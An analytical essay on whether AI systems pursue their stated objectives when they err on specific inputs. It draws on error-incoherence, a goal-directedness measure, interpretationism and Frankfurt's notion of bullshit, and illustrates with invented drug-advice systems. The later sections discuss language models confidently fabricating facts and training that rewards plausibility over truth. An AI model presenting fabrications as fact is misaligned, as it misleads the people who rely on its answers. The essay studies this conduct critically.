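# Global and local commitment: can an AI system pursue its stated objective and still fail on particular inputs?

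## The question and two example systems

Developers build most AI systems for a purpose they can state in a sentence, such as sorting mail or answering questions about medicines. They then judge the system by how often it achieves that purpose. A system can do what its developers want in nearly every case and still fail on particular inputs. It isn't obvious whether such a system pursues its purpose and makes mistakes, pursues it only some of the time, or pursues something slightly different all of the time. The answer matters to anyone who has to predict what the system will do next or decide how far to rely on it.

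Two invented systems illustrate the problem. Each answers yes or no to whether a patient can safely take a combination of drugs together, and each is right 98% of the time. System A has a 2% chance of error each time it answers, whatever the drugs and however often it has been asked the same question. System B is always wrong about combinations that contain one particular drug, which make up 2% of the questions it gets, and always right about the rest.

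Suppose an examiner asks each system the same 1,000 typical questions. System B gets 20 wrong and System A gets about 20 wrong, give or take four or five, so the examiner can't tell them apart by score. If the examiner repeats the questions, System B fails on the same 20, while System A fails on a new set of about 20, with fewer than one repeated failure on average. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would cut System A's error rate to roughly 0.12% but leave System B's unchanged. Every user of System A faces a small risk of a wrong answer, whereas a patient taking the one drug System B gets wrong receives a wrong answer every time.

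Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They put the same questions to the same models many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into bias, which is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. They call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*. It ranges from 0, where every mistake is consistent, to 1, where none is.

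To calculate error-incoherence for the two systems, we can use squared error, one of several measures that Hägele and colleagues tried, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. System A's average answer to any question is 0.98, so its squared bias is 0.02², or 0.0004, and its variance is 0.98 × 0.02, or 0.0196. These add up to its error of 0.02, and dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of 0.98. System B's answer to a given question never varies, so all of its 0.02 error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The two systems have the same error but are almost at opposite ends of the error-incoherence scale. This measure describes the pattern of a system's errors, and it takes a further step to infer what the system pursues.

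Real systems are messier, but both patterns have rough counterparts. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, published in 2025, compared the three chatbots on Thai drug-information questions. ChatGPT answered every question about general product information and adverse effects fully correctly, while all three chatbots did poorly on children's medicines, pharmacy law and drug identification, among other categories. This pattern resembles System B's, though the evidence is limited because each category had only four questions. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* tested Copilot and Gemini by asking each the same patient questions three times. Gemini occasionally refused to answer a question on one, two or all three attempts. This is at best a loose match for System A, because a refusal is not a wrong answer. Newer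 models have since replaced those in both studies, so the results don't show how current models perform.

### What the terms mean

It is hard to say whether each system pursues its stated objective, partly because "objective" can mean two things here. The *stated objective* is what the developer or operator says the system is for. In both examples, it is to tell the person asking whether the combination is safe. The *ascribed objective* is the one an observer attributes to a system to explain or predict its behaviour, and it may differ from the stated objective.

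European law draws a similar distinction. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its having "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, describe implicit objectives as goals that nobody has stated but that one may deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. These are close to ascribed objectives. Explicit objectives match stated objectives less closely. The Commission means objectives that the developer has encoded directly in the system, such as a cost function to optimise, and a developer can say that a system is for one thing and encode another. The guidelines also distinguish both kinds of objective from the intended purpose, which is the use that the provider has in mind.

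One of the European Commission's examples is a company's virtual assistant whose objective is to answer questions about a set of documents with high accuracy and a low rate of failures. This objective allows for some failures. If the stated objective of Systems A and B were only to be right 98% of the time, both would meet it. But their stated objective covers whichever combination someone asks about, so the 2% they get wrong is hard to reconcile with it.

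Ascribing an objective to a system is less certain than reading its stated objective on a product page. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that there is no established method for doing it reliably, although philosophers and economists have long valued the practice for its power to explain and predict behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can objectively measure goal-directedness, the degree to which behaviour is directed at some objective, because any such measure only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. If that is right, the claim that System B pursues sound advice is partly a claim about the observer's model. Some ascriptions could still be better than others, because some models fit much better.

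A system has *global commitment* to an objective if its behaviour as a whole is directed at that objective. It has *local commitment* on an input if it produces its output in pursuit of the objective, even if the output is wrong. It has *local success* on an input if its output meets the objective, even if the system was not pursuing the objective when it produced that output.

"Global commitment" and "local commitment" have no settled technical meaning, so these definitions only fix how this report uses the terms. Other work uses similar words differently. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) applies "globally coherent" and "locally coherent" to preferences. An agent may rank its options consistently within one context, so that a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) can represent its preferences there, without ranking them consistently across all contexts. *Persistence,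 Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) treats commitment as persistence, defining an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which it can drop the goal.

People tend to confuse the claim that a single objective explains a system's behaviour as a whole with the claim that the system produces every output for that objective. Inferring the second from the first without further argument is the fallacy of division. A crowd can fill a stadium, for example, though no one person in it does. The inference is sometimes sound, because some properties of a whole do apply to its parts. If a parcel weighs less than a kilogram, so does everything inside it. Much of the rest of the argument is about whether pursuit is such a property. The objective of giving correct safety advice predicts 98 in 100 of System B's answers. That alone doesn't establish what led to the other two,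 or even that the system produced each of the 98 in order to be correct.

Some work on AI safety needs a claim about a system's behaviour on every input, not just its behaviour overall. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a system "fully aligned" only if it would not behave in misaligned ways on any input compatible with the physical conditions of our universe. But he counts bad behaviour as misaligned only when it arises from problems with the system's objectives in particular, so System B's wrong answers may or may not disqualify it, depending on what caused them.

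### Aiming and hitting

An archer shows why local commitment and local success have to stay apart. One archer takes careful aim and misses, because a gust carries the arrow wide. Another is chatting to a friend, lets go of the string without looking, and hits the bullseye. The first has local commitment without local success, and the second has local success without local commitment. The same four combinations turn up with drug questions:

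| | The output meets the objective | The output does not meet the objective |
|---|---|---|
| **In pursuit of the objective** | The archer aims and hits. A system checks the interaction and answers correctly. | The archer aims and misses. A system checks the interaction against an outdated record and answers wrongly. |
| **Not in pursuit of it** | The careless archer hits. A program tosses a coin and happens to be right. | The careless archer misses. The coin comes up wrong. |

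The bottom row matters more than usual for systems that answer yes or no, since a coin would be right half the time.

The archer is an old example from the third book of *De Finibus*, where Cicero sets out the Stoic view that the ultimate end of a man aiming a spear or arrow is to do all he can to aim straight. On this view, hitting the mark is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". This is a clear case of caring about what local commitment picks out and treating local success as a separate matter. Few hospitals would buy a drug adviser on those terms, because they want its advice to be correct.

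Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, judges a shot in three ways: whether it is accurate, whether it is adroit (skilful), and whether it is apt (accurate because adroit). His test case is an arrow that one gust blows off course and a second blows back, so that it hits the bullseye. The shot is adroit and accurate but not apt, because the archer's skill doesn't account for the hit. In the terms used here, the archer has both local commitment and local success, but the success is luck. Similarly, a right answer from a system that was pursuing the right answer can be weak evidence of how well the system will do next time.

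Sosa writes that even a thermostat and a heart have aims, though these aims don't motivate them. In conversation with Marshall, in *the virtue epistemologist*, he calls this kind of aiming functional, as opposed to intentional. The definition of local commitment allows functional aiming, so we can ask whether a machine produced a given answer in pursuit of its objective without first deciding whether it has a mind. We need more evidence than the answer itself to tell, because a bare "yes" looks the same in either row of the table.

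### Three positions and where they part

There are three main views on whether a system with a record like these pursues its stated objective. The first is that an objective belongs to behaviour as a whole, so a system pursues it if the objective explains the whole well enough, exceptions included. The second is that a system must pursue the objective case by case, and fails to do so wherever it produces an output for some other reason or for none. The third is that training or design has given the system a standing policy or function that covers every case, including the failures.

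A wrong answer might come from inability, chance or a lack of pursuit of the objective. System A's errors look like chance. System B's are harder to classify, and the literature supports two readings of them. Hägele and colleagues interpret consistent error as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect the limits of a system's abilities rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

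The yes-or-no format sharpens that disagreement. Suppose the troublesome drug is dangerous in every combination and System B always answers "safe". The system could simply have no information about the drug and fall back on a default. Now suppose the drug is safe in many combinations and dangerous in many others, and System B gets every one of them backwards. Lack of information is a poor explanation here, because a system with no information would sometimes be right by luck. System B would seem either to track the correct answer and reverse it, or to apply a rule that gives the wrong answer for every one of these combinations. Both cases fit the description of System B, and both give a score of 98%.

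A second dispute concerns which objective a record with exceptions supports. "Say whether the combination is safe" fits 98% of System B's answers. "Say whether it is safe, unless it contains this drug, and in that case say the opposite" fits all of them, but the extra clause looks contrived. Philosophers have had a version of this dispute about real chatbots. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) hold that ChatGPT aims at truth even though it produces falsehoods, much as people do. They report an objection from Emma Borg, who argues that the norm for such systems is plausibility because they habitually produce plausible falsehoods alongside truths. Most plausible answers to ordinary questions are also true, so both ascriptions fit most of the record. They differ over the failures, which are also the cases that the first dispute leaves unexplained.

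The remaining disagreement is over whether good cases can offset bad ones. Averaging assumes they can, since it weighs 49 right answers against each wrong one. Under Carlsmith's standard, a single misaligned response to a possible input is enough for a system to fail. For a patient who takes the one drug System B gets wrong, the 98% consists of answers to other people's questions, which is a good reason for the patient not to rely on System B. The three positions differ on whether it is also a reason to deny that System B pursues its stated objective.

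## The view that an objective belongs to behaviour as a whole

A pharmacist who gives good advice all year and misreads one label in March is still trying to give good advice. People credit her with that aim because it makes sense of what she does over the year, not because they find a separate act of trying behind each sentence. They attribute the misread label to something else, such as tiredness or poor light. If an objective belongs to behaviour as a whole, we should treat Systems A and B the same way.

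### Goals as good explanations

This view draws on interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the thesis that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Most people would accept such an explanation as evidence of a desire, but an interpretationist holds that a good explanation is enough to establish that the system has the desire, even if no internal part corresponds to it and the system is not conscious.

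The theory's best-known sources are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Arghal and colleagues list David Lewis with them among the philosophers who saw the value of ascribing goals to agents. Davidson tied interpretation to a principle of charity, which Cappelen and Dever describe as a requirement to make a speaker's utterances come out true. The principle is more plausible as a rule about a speaker's utterances as a whole, because if it applied strictly to each one, nobody would ever be mistaken. An interpreter can then let some utterances come out false when the alternative is to attribute something stranger to the speaker. Lewis held that natural languages rest on conventions of truthfulness and trust, and a convention can also survive breaches. Driving on the left is still the convention in Britain, even though someone occasionally drives on the right.

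Interpretationists also attribute beliefs along with goals. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that on this view a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. So an observer can still attribute a goal to a system when one of its actions fails to achieve that goal. A man who wants sugar in his coffee and spoons in salt probably believes that the salt is sugar. Likewise, if System B answers "safe" whenever the troublesome drug comes up, the observer can say that it aims to give correct advice and has a false belief about that drug. On this reading, System B is still pursuing its objective when it answers wrongly, so it has local commitment without local success.

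This move needs limits, because an observer who can attribute strange enough beliefs could reconcile any behaviour with any goal. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power (whether it makes predictions across a wide range of circumstances that one can specify independently) and its tractability (how easily one can derive the predictions). The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground lacks power, since nobody can say independently when an apple wants to fall. The explanation that a woman buys coffee because she wants some has much more power, since it lets us predict that she won't want more after several cups and may want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would describe her more accurately, but it is less tractable, since nobody could use it to predict whether she will want coffee.

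The hypothesis that System A is trying to say whether the combination is safe does well by these standards. It correctly predicts 98 answers in 100, it covers any combination an examiner might pick, and the examiner can derive a prediction just by looking up the correct answer. The same is true of System B. An explanation of System B that mentioned the one drug would be more accurate and slightly less simple, but whether it would describe a different objective is also disputed.

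People, like System A, sometimes behave in ways that don't fit their beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald mention shivering, digestion, speech errors and invented memories. A person's beliefs and desires don't explain a shiver, and they give the wrong prediction for a slip of the tongue, so we explain both with biology. This doesn't show that people lack beliefs and desires, provided that enough of their other behaviour fits. If System A's wrong answers are like slips of the tongue, it has global commitment to its objective but lacks local commitment on those particular inputs. An interpretationist can accept this because their claim is only about what explains behaviour overall.

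### Language models that get things wrong

Lederman and Mahowald came to the theory through a puzzle about names. A chatbot can coin a new name for someone, such as "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, but on standard theories, introducing a name requires an intention. They argue that interpretationists already have a case for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to language models, and that attributing intentions would solve the puzzle.

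Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model may reply that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. We could correctly explain this reply in terms of the training data and the model's weights, but that explanation would be far too unwieldy to yield predictions. If we instead say that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history, we can easily predict most of the reply. Now suppose the model hallucinates, presenting a made-up statement as fact, and adds with no evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard. Attributing a belief to the model may still be useful, because it lets us predict that the model will put Lu's office in Cambridge. The attribution would stop being useful if the model's further answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent. If its answers about everything were that inconsistent, an interpretationist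 would deny that it had any beliefs.

So it matters whether a system's errors are consistent with each other, as well as how many there are, and Systems A and B differ in this. If we assume that System A has a false belief about the drugs in a question it got wrong, we will predict its behaviour badly, because it will almost certainly answer correctly next time. The same assumption about System B predicts its repeated mistakes well. This makes System B's errors easier to read as sincere attempts than System A's, as long as System B errs in one direction. If it gets every answer about the drug backwards, no simple false belief explains the pattern.

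Goldstein and Levinstein are slower to draw conclusions about minds. They argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but that a system could have those and still behave too haphazardly to count as wanting anything. For them, the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that promoting a goal best explains them. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but the evidence as a whole inconclusive. One of their doubts is that a pure language model only produces text, which at first glance leaves it little scope for complex action. Systems A and B have even less, since they can only answer yes or no. An interpretationist who ascribes an objective to them therefore ascribes much less than the pharmacist's wish to give good advice.

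### Whether errors count against an aim

Cappelen and Dever defend a similar conclusion about ChatGPT without relying on interpretationism. They start from what users observe, such as that ChatGPT answers their questions, and ask whether its errors are a reason to withdraw that observation. They call the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a linguistic or cognitive capacity is missing the *performance–existence fallacy*. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and walk away mid-conversation, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs. Aliens with perfect recall could use the same bad reasoning to conclude that humans have no minds, because humans can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

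This is too strong as a general principle, since poor performance is often some evidence against a capacity. Cappelen and Dever seem to accept this when they discuss a runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes, whom nobody could take seriously as an Olympic prospect. They allow that a bad enough record could undermine a claim to a capacity, but argue that the records of language models aren't bad in a way that does so.

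One charge is that the models fail too often. In a test that Cappelen and Dever discuss, an early ChatGPT model solved 1% of a set of block-stacking puzzles, while people solved 78%. They reply that a later model did much better in their own informal trials. They add that a success rate depends on the choice of tasks, and that a language model would probably beat a child on some sets and lose on others. Another charge is that the errors are too wild. When asked for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, ChatGPT 3.5 once credited a Dave Yeates with walking across at low tide in about five hours. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the question had no correct direct answer, so a system with a strong compulsion to answer had to produce nonsense. The models in these examples are now several generations old, and the argument has to rest on the comparison with humans.

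The objection most relevant to System B concerns errors in easy cases. Someone who adds 3,477 and 2,508 and gets 5,975 can still add, but someone who says that 1 and 1 make 3 perhaps can't. Cappelen and Dever answer that a case which is normal for humans may be abnormal for a language model. A hollow mask can fool a person with good eyesight into seeing a face that bulges outwards, because human vision works on the assumption that most objects are convex. System B's failure resembles the mask illusion if the drug it fails on hardly appears in its data, but that explanation is hard to believe if the drug is as familiar as aspirin.

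Cappelen and Dever's most useful example for Systems A and B is a safecracker who fails to open a safe during a bank robbery. Perhaps he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones. It is then more useful to credit him with the narrower ability, since the gang can choose which banks to rob. Or perhaps the drill slipped and nobody knows why. Any narrower description would then be little more than a list of the locks he has and hasn't opened, which wouldn't help the gang plan the next robbery, so it is better to say that he can crack safes and sometimes fails. The slipped drill matches System A and the biometric lock matches System B. Cappelen and Dever insist that there is no general recipe for such choices. Still, by their reasoning, a hospital that has found System B's pattern has a good practical reason to stop saying simply that the system can tell whether a combination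 is safe. This reason concerns only System B's ability, which it could lack in these cases while keeping the aim.

Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT aims at truth. A heart has the aim of circulating blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so, and a juicer has the aim of extracting juice because its designers intended it to. Neither explanation fits ChatGPT well, because it has no evolutionary history and its designers didn't choose its final internal weights. Cappelen and Dever propose that its aim comes from its development instead. During training, an automatic score determines which weights persist, somewhat as selection does with organisms. Cappelen and Dever assume for the sake of argument that the people who wrote the training text were trying to say true things. On their account, a system that comes out of this process producing similar text has acquired the aim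 of tracking truth.

The weak point is that the training score may not favour truth over plausibility. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the first phase of training rewards good predictions of the next word and puts no direct pressure on a model to represent truth, although later training adds other rewards. If a model is scored on how closely its output resembles mostly true text, a falsehood that resembles that text as closely as a truth does would score just as well. Emma Borg raises a similar objection about plausibility. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also produce falsehoods and still aim at truth. This shows that hallucinations don't rule out that aim, but it leaves open whether training selected for truth or for plausibility. Even if ChatGPT as a whole aims at truth, it doesn't follow that each hallucination was an attempt to say something true.

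### A measure of goal-directedness

So far, how well an objective explains a system's behaviour has been a matter of judgement. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's version of the idea into a number, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given objective than by supposing that it acts at random. The calculation has four steps:

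1. Choose a utility function to express the objective under test.
2. Build a family of model policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, the family contains the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible otherwise ("maximum entropy" is the technical term for this). The family runs from completely reliable pursuit of the objective, through coin-tossing, to completely reliable avoidance.
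3. Find the member of the family that best predicts what the system does. The test is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each action the system took.
4. Subtract the same average for a policy that chooses uniformly at random. The difference is the score.

The second step lets an imperfect system count as goal-directed. If a system is clumsy, the model of it includes that clumsiness, and the test is how well the model predicts the system's behaviour.

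MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options with natural logarithms. A mouse that goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19. In bits, the scores are 1 and about 0.28. The score drops steeply because the second mouse is still fairly hard to distinguish from one that chooses at random.

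For Systems A and B, let a right answer have a utility of 1 and a wrong answer a utility of 0. This utility function treats all questions alike, so each model policy in the family has the same probability of answering correctly whatever the question. The model that best predicts System A is the one with a probability of 0.98. A coin would give either answer a probability of 0.5. Each right answer therefore adds log₂(0.98/0.5), or 0.97 bits, in favour of the hypothesis that System A pursues correct advice, and each wrong answer takes away 4.64 bits, because log₂(0.02/0.5) is −4.64. The average is

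0.98 × 0.97 − 0.02 × 4.64 ≈ 0.86 bits

out of a possible 1. One can reach the same figure by taking the binary entropy of 0.98, which is the average uncertainty about whether an answer will be right and comes to about 0.14 bits, and subtracting it from 1.

This calculation doesn't depend on which questions System A got wrong or on whether it would get them wrong again. System B is also right 98% of the time, so the same model predicts it best and it also scores 0.86 bits. An examiner who tests for the stated objective can't tell the two systems apart by this measure, although their error-incoherence is 0.98 and 0. A wrong answer lowers the score by nearly five times as much as a right answer raises it, but there are 49 right answers for each wrong one, and the measure reports only the total. The score describes the policy as a whole and doesn't assess any single output. It also doesn't adjust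 separately for what the system is able to do, as some other measures try to.

The result changes if the examiner scores the questions that involve the troublesome drug separately from the rest. System B is always wrong on those questions and always right on the others, but it scores a full 1 bit on both sets, because a policy that reliably avoids an outcome is as far from random as one that reliably achieves it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance, which would give System B −1 on the questions that involve the drug. System A scores 0.86 on both sets. So the measure can distinguish the two systems once someone knows how to divide the questions, but the overall score doesn't show how to divide them.

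The overall score also depends on the mix of questions. In a clinic where the troublesome drug came up in 10% of questions instead of 2%, System B's score would fall to 0.53 while System A's stayed at 0.86, even though neither system would answer any question differently. MacDermott and colleagues list a version of this among the limitations of their measure. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a small initial difference leads them into different situations.

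MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal square without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it off course. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero, as it should. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, giving the agent an optimal policy for each goal size. Its score for the stated reward still fell as the goal grew. Their explanation is that success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit when more policies would succeed. For the same reason, an adviser that only answers yes or no can score at most 1 bit per answer, while one that reliably picked the right answer from 16 options could score 4 bits. The experiments were small, and the researchers warn that the calculation may be intractable for larger problems.

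### Whether the measure is objective

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard object to this measure in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They imagine the mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can get it cheese, so all strategies are equally good, and aimless wandering looks the same as a search. They conclude that the definition is too permissive without qualification, because it would make any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

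The formal definition doesn't have that consequence. If every policy earns the same utility, the family contains only the most random policy, which predicts no better than chance, so the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is always zero for a utility function that the system's decisions can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard grant this in a footnote, but they add that zero is also the highest score any behaviour can get in that grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. This objection is better than their first. A mouse that searches the empty grid as methodically as it can gets the same score as one that wanders, so the measure misses any pursuit that has no chance of success. MacDermott and colleagues would probably agree, since they say that their score measures evidence of goal-directedness and that a system may be goal-directed even without such evidence.

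In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Because the mouse's moves still lead to different positions along the way, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that whether it affects the outcome, and so counts as goal-directed, depends on how one sets up the model. The setup affects the score less than they suggest. As long as the utility depends only on ending up in the hole, every policy has the same utility and the score is again zero. The score could be higher only if the utility also depended on something like the route, which would be a different objective.

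Their point about how finely one describes a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. One can always add another condition to a goal, and it is hard to say in general what would distinguish a system that pursues the goal with that condition from one that pursues it without. System B's objective could be to say whether a combination is safe, whether it is safe for adults, or whether a particular reference book lists it as safe. If these descriptions agree on every question the examiner asks, they give the same score. MacDermott and colleagues concede that much depends on the choice of variables. At one extreme, given a rich enough set of utility functions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation is as goal-directed as possible towards its own actions. They say that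 scoring a language model against the text it outputs would therefore tell us little.

Rajcic and Søgaard add that the calculation becomes intractable when agents influence one another, as when two mice compete for the same cheese. Their deeper argument that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively comes from Dennett's own theory. If a goal is whatever best helps an observer predict a system, several interpretations can be equally valid as long as each predicts well in its own context.

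Defenders of the measure can accept much of this. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint on human override of AI agents, answers the general worry that attributing a goal is only interpretation. It argues that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. This fairly describes the 0.86 bits, since two examiners who agree on the questions and on a utility of 1 for a right answer will get the same figure whatever they think of System B. Interpretationists also deny that an explanation is good just because an observer thinks it is. In Lederman and Mahowald's example, someone talks for an hour to ELIZA, an early chatbot, and becomes convinced that it has beliefs and desires. That person is wrong because the hypothesis that ELIZA works from a lookup table better predicts its replies, including its mistakes.

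Even with this defence, someone must still choose which objective to test. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings. On those terms, the two sides are not very far apart. They still disagree about whether the score reveals a property of the system, but an examiner could use the score whichever side is right.

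Arghal and colleagues respond to the weaknesses of purely behavioural measures by also looking inside the system. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, steer towards a goal square in a grid, and trained probes, small classifiers that try to extract information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this approach can find goals, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal workings. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, and their probes did no better than chance at identifying from a network's weights which task it had learned. This result is only weak evidence against Arghal and colleagues' method, because Rajcic and Søgaard's probes had to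 generalise across separately trained networks, whereas Arghal and colleagues studied the activity of a single model as it worked.

In the same experiments, Arghal and colleagues tested how the agent handled distractions by putting a key in some grids that had no door for it to open. The agent picked up the useless key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts. The goal therefore explains the agent's behaviour as a whole very well, even though it is a poor explanation of the detours towards the key.

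## The view that an objective must be pursued in each case

Someone who thinks a system must pursue its objective in each case can accept that Arghal and colleagues' agent nearly always reached its goal square, but deny that it was pursuing the square while it went after a useless key.

The view is most plausible when the objective is to tell the truth, because people make assertions one at a time and to particular listeners. In *The Polite Liar*, a preprint on language models, DeVilling (2025) argues that to assert something is to present oneself as in a position to make the claim. A patient who asks System B about two drugs gets one such assertion. If System B produced it without regard to whether it was true, its answers to other patients don't change that. The philosopher Selim Berker raises a similar objection to excusing one bad belief because it leads to many true ones.

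### Being right without caring

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word a technical meaning that explains how someone can say true things without caring about the truth. A liar has to keep track of what he thinks is true, because he wants his listener to believe something else, but a bullshitter has no need to, since he is trying neither to report the truth nor to hide it. In a passage quoted in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Frankfurt writes that the truth-values of the bullshitter's statements are "of no central interest to him". He also points out that bullshit need not be false. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, which may well be true, though he neither knows nor cares whether it is.

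Suppose a tour guide tells visitors whatever will please them. He got most of his stories from a good guidebook, and visitors happen to like the true ones, so 98% of what he says is true. If someone asks about a house that isn't in the book, he makes something up in the same confident voice. His record is as good as System B's, but it doesn't show that he cares about the truth, because a guide who only wants to please and a guide who checks everything but makes honest mistakes could both be right 98% of the time.

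The first guide tells visitors what they want to hear, so he is right only when that is also the truth. The second guide's mistakes are not especially likely to occur when the truth is unwelcome. This difference matters to anyone who relies on the guides, and it is the best reason to ask about local commitment as well as the overall record.

### From how a model is built to what it outputs

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued that ChatGPT is a bullshitter in roughly Frankfurt's sense. They count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what he is up to, as when a student who hasn't done the reading tries to sound as if he has, and soft bullshit otherwise. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft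 Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, says that Frankfurt wavers between the two. Some of Frankfurt's examples do look soft. In one, Fania Pascal told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over, and she was hardly trying to deceive him about her knowledge of dogs.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, they reflect a design whose purpose is to continue a text in a likely way, which makes for convincing rather than accurate output. They accept that likely sentences are often true, because people who write things down are right more often than chance. But they point out that human bullshitters can be too, and conclude that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right.

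"ChatGPT is Bullshit" is more tentative about hard bullshit. It suggests that training resembles selection and gives ChatGPT the function of passing for a normal conversational partner, although Cappelen and Dever start from a similar premise and conclude that ChatGPT aims at truth. The paper also uses the interpretationist's own test against ChatGPT, arguing that we will predict it badly if we credit it with a desire to convey truth. That judgement was about the models of the time and wouldn't carry over to System A or System B, since we can predict 98 in 100 of their answers from the truth.

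The conclusion about soft bullshit covers every output, which is defensible. If one process produces all of a system's answers and never takes account of the truth, then the system produces every answer without regard to the truth. A program that tosses a coin to answer each question is indifferent to the truth on every question, including the half it gets right. This inference is safer than concluding from a good overall record that a system pursues truth in each answer, which risks the fallacy of division.

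But the inference depends on the premise that the process takes no account of the truth, and neither branch of the argument establishes it. The first branch relies on a lack of intentions, but a thermometer has no intentions either, and its reading depends closely on the temperature. Hicks, Humphries and Slater consider the similar problem that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like speech and is designed to convince. This may explain why the word suits ChatGPT better than it suits a rock, but it doesn't show whether the truth affects ChatGPT's output.

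The second branch is an inference from what a system's developers reward to how the system works. Suppose a pharmacy pays a trainee purely according to her customers' ratings. She may still look up every drug interaction, because customers give low ratings to someone whose advice makes them ill. She then checks what is true even though her pay depends only on ratings. Similarly, a developer who rewards a model for predicting text may end up with a model that represents facts about the world and uses them to make its predictions. Whether this has happened depends on the particular model and can't be determined from a description of its training.

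DeVilling makes a similar inference from a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. He argues that people prefer fluent, confident answers to admissions of ignorance, and that the reward therefore favours satisfying answers over true ones. For example, a model with no access to shipping records may tell a customer that a parcel should arrive within three to five business days. This plausibly explains such answers, but DeVilling goes too far in concluding that truth has no effect on the reward, because people who notice that an answer is false can mark it down. He also acknowledges that Anthropic includes truthfulness among the principles it uses in training.

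### Checking the facts and judging the output

Fisher thinks that Hicks, Humphries and Slater are broadly right about the resemblance to human bullshit, but she objects to their argument for it. They treat indifference as the absence of an attitude, so that a machine without a mind is automatically indifferent to the truth of what it says. Fisher replies that a machine without a mind might not be saying anything. Wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound, and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", without either being a speaker.

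She therefore asks a question that doesn't depend on whether the model has a mind: does available information that would confirm or refute a statement constrain whether the model makes it? A model engages in what she calls *mindless bullshitting* when it answers a request for facts with a statement it hasn't assessed for truth. Answering a request for a short story doesn't count, because the user isn't looking for reliable information.

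Fisher thinks that language models bullshit by default because, as far as anyone knows, predicting the next word doesn't involve assessing whether a statement is true. Developers can add such an assessment. A model could compare a draft answer with reference texts before the user sees it, retrieve a statement from an outside source, or pass a calculation to separate software such as Wolfram Alpha. Fisher says that a model is not bullshitting when it does this. The same chatbot could therefore bullshit in answering one question but not the next.

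It can be hard to tell from the output which of these has happened. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described in detail a fall in the summer of 1992. A month later, it responded to the same prompt that there was no record of such a fall. Fisher had the impression that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but she adds that other users were still getting false accounts. A model could also learn to turn down questions of this type without checking anything.

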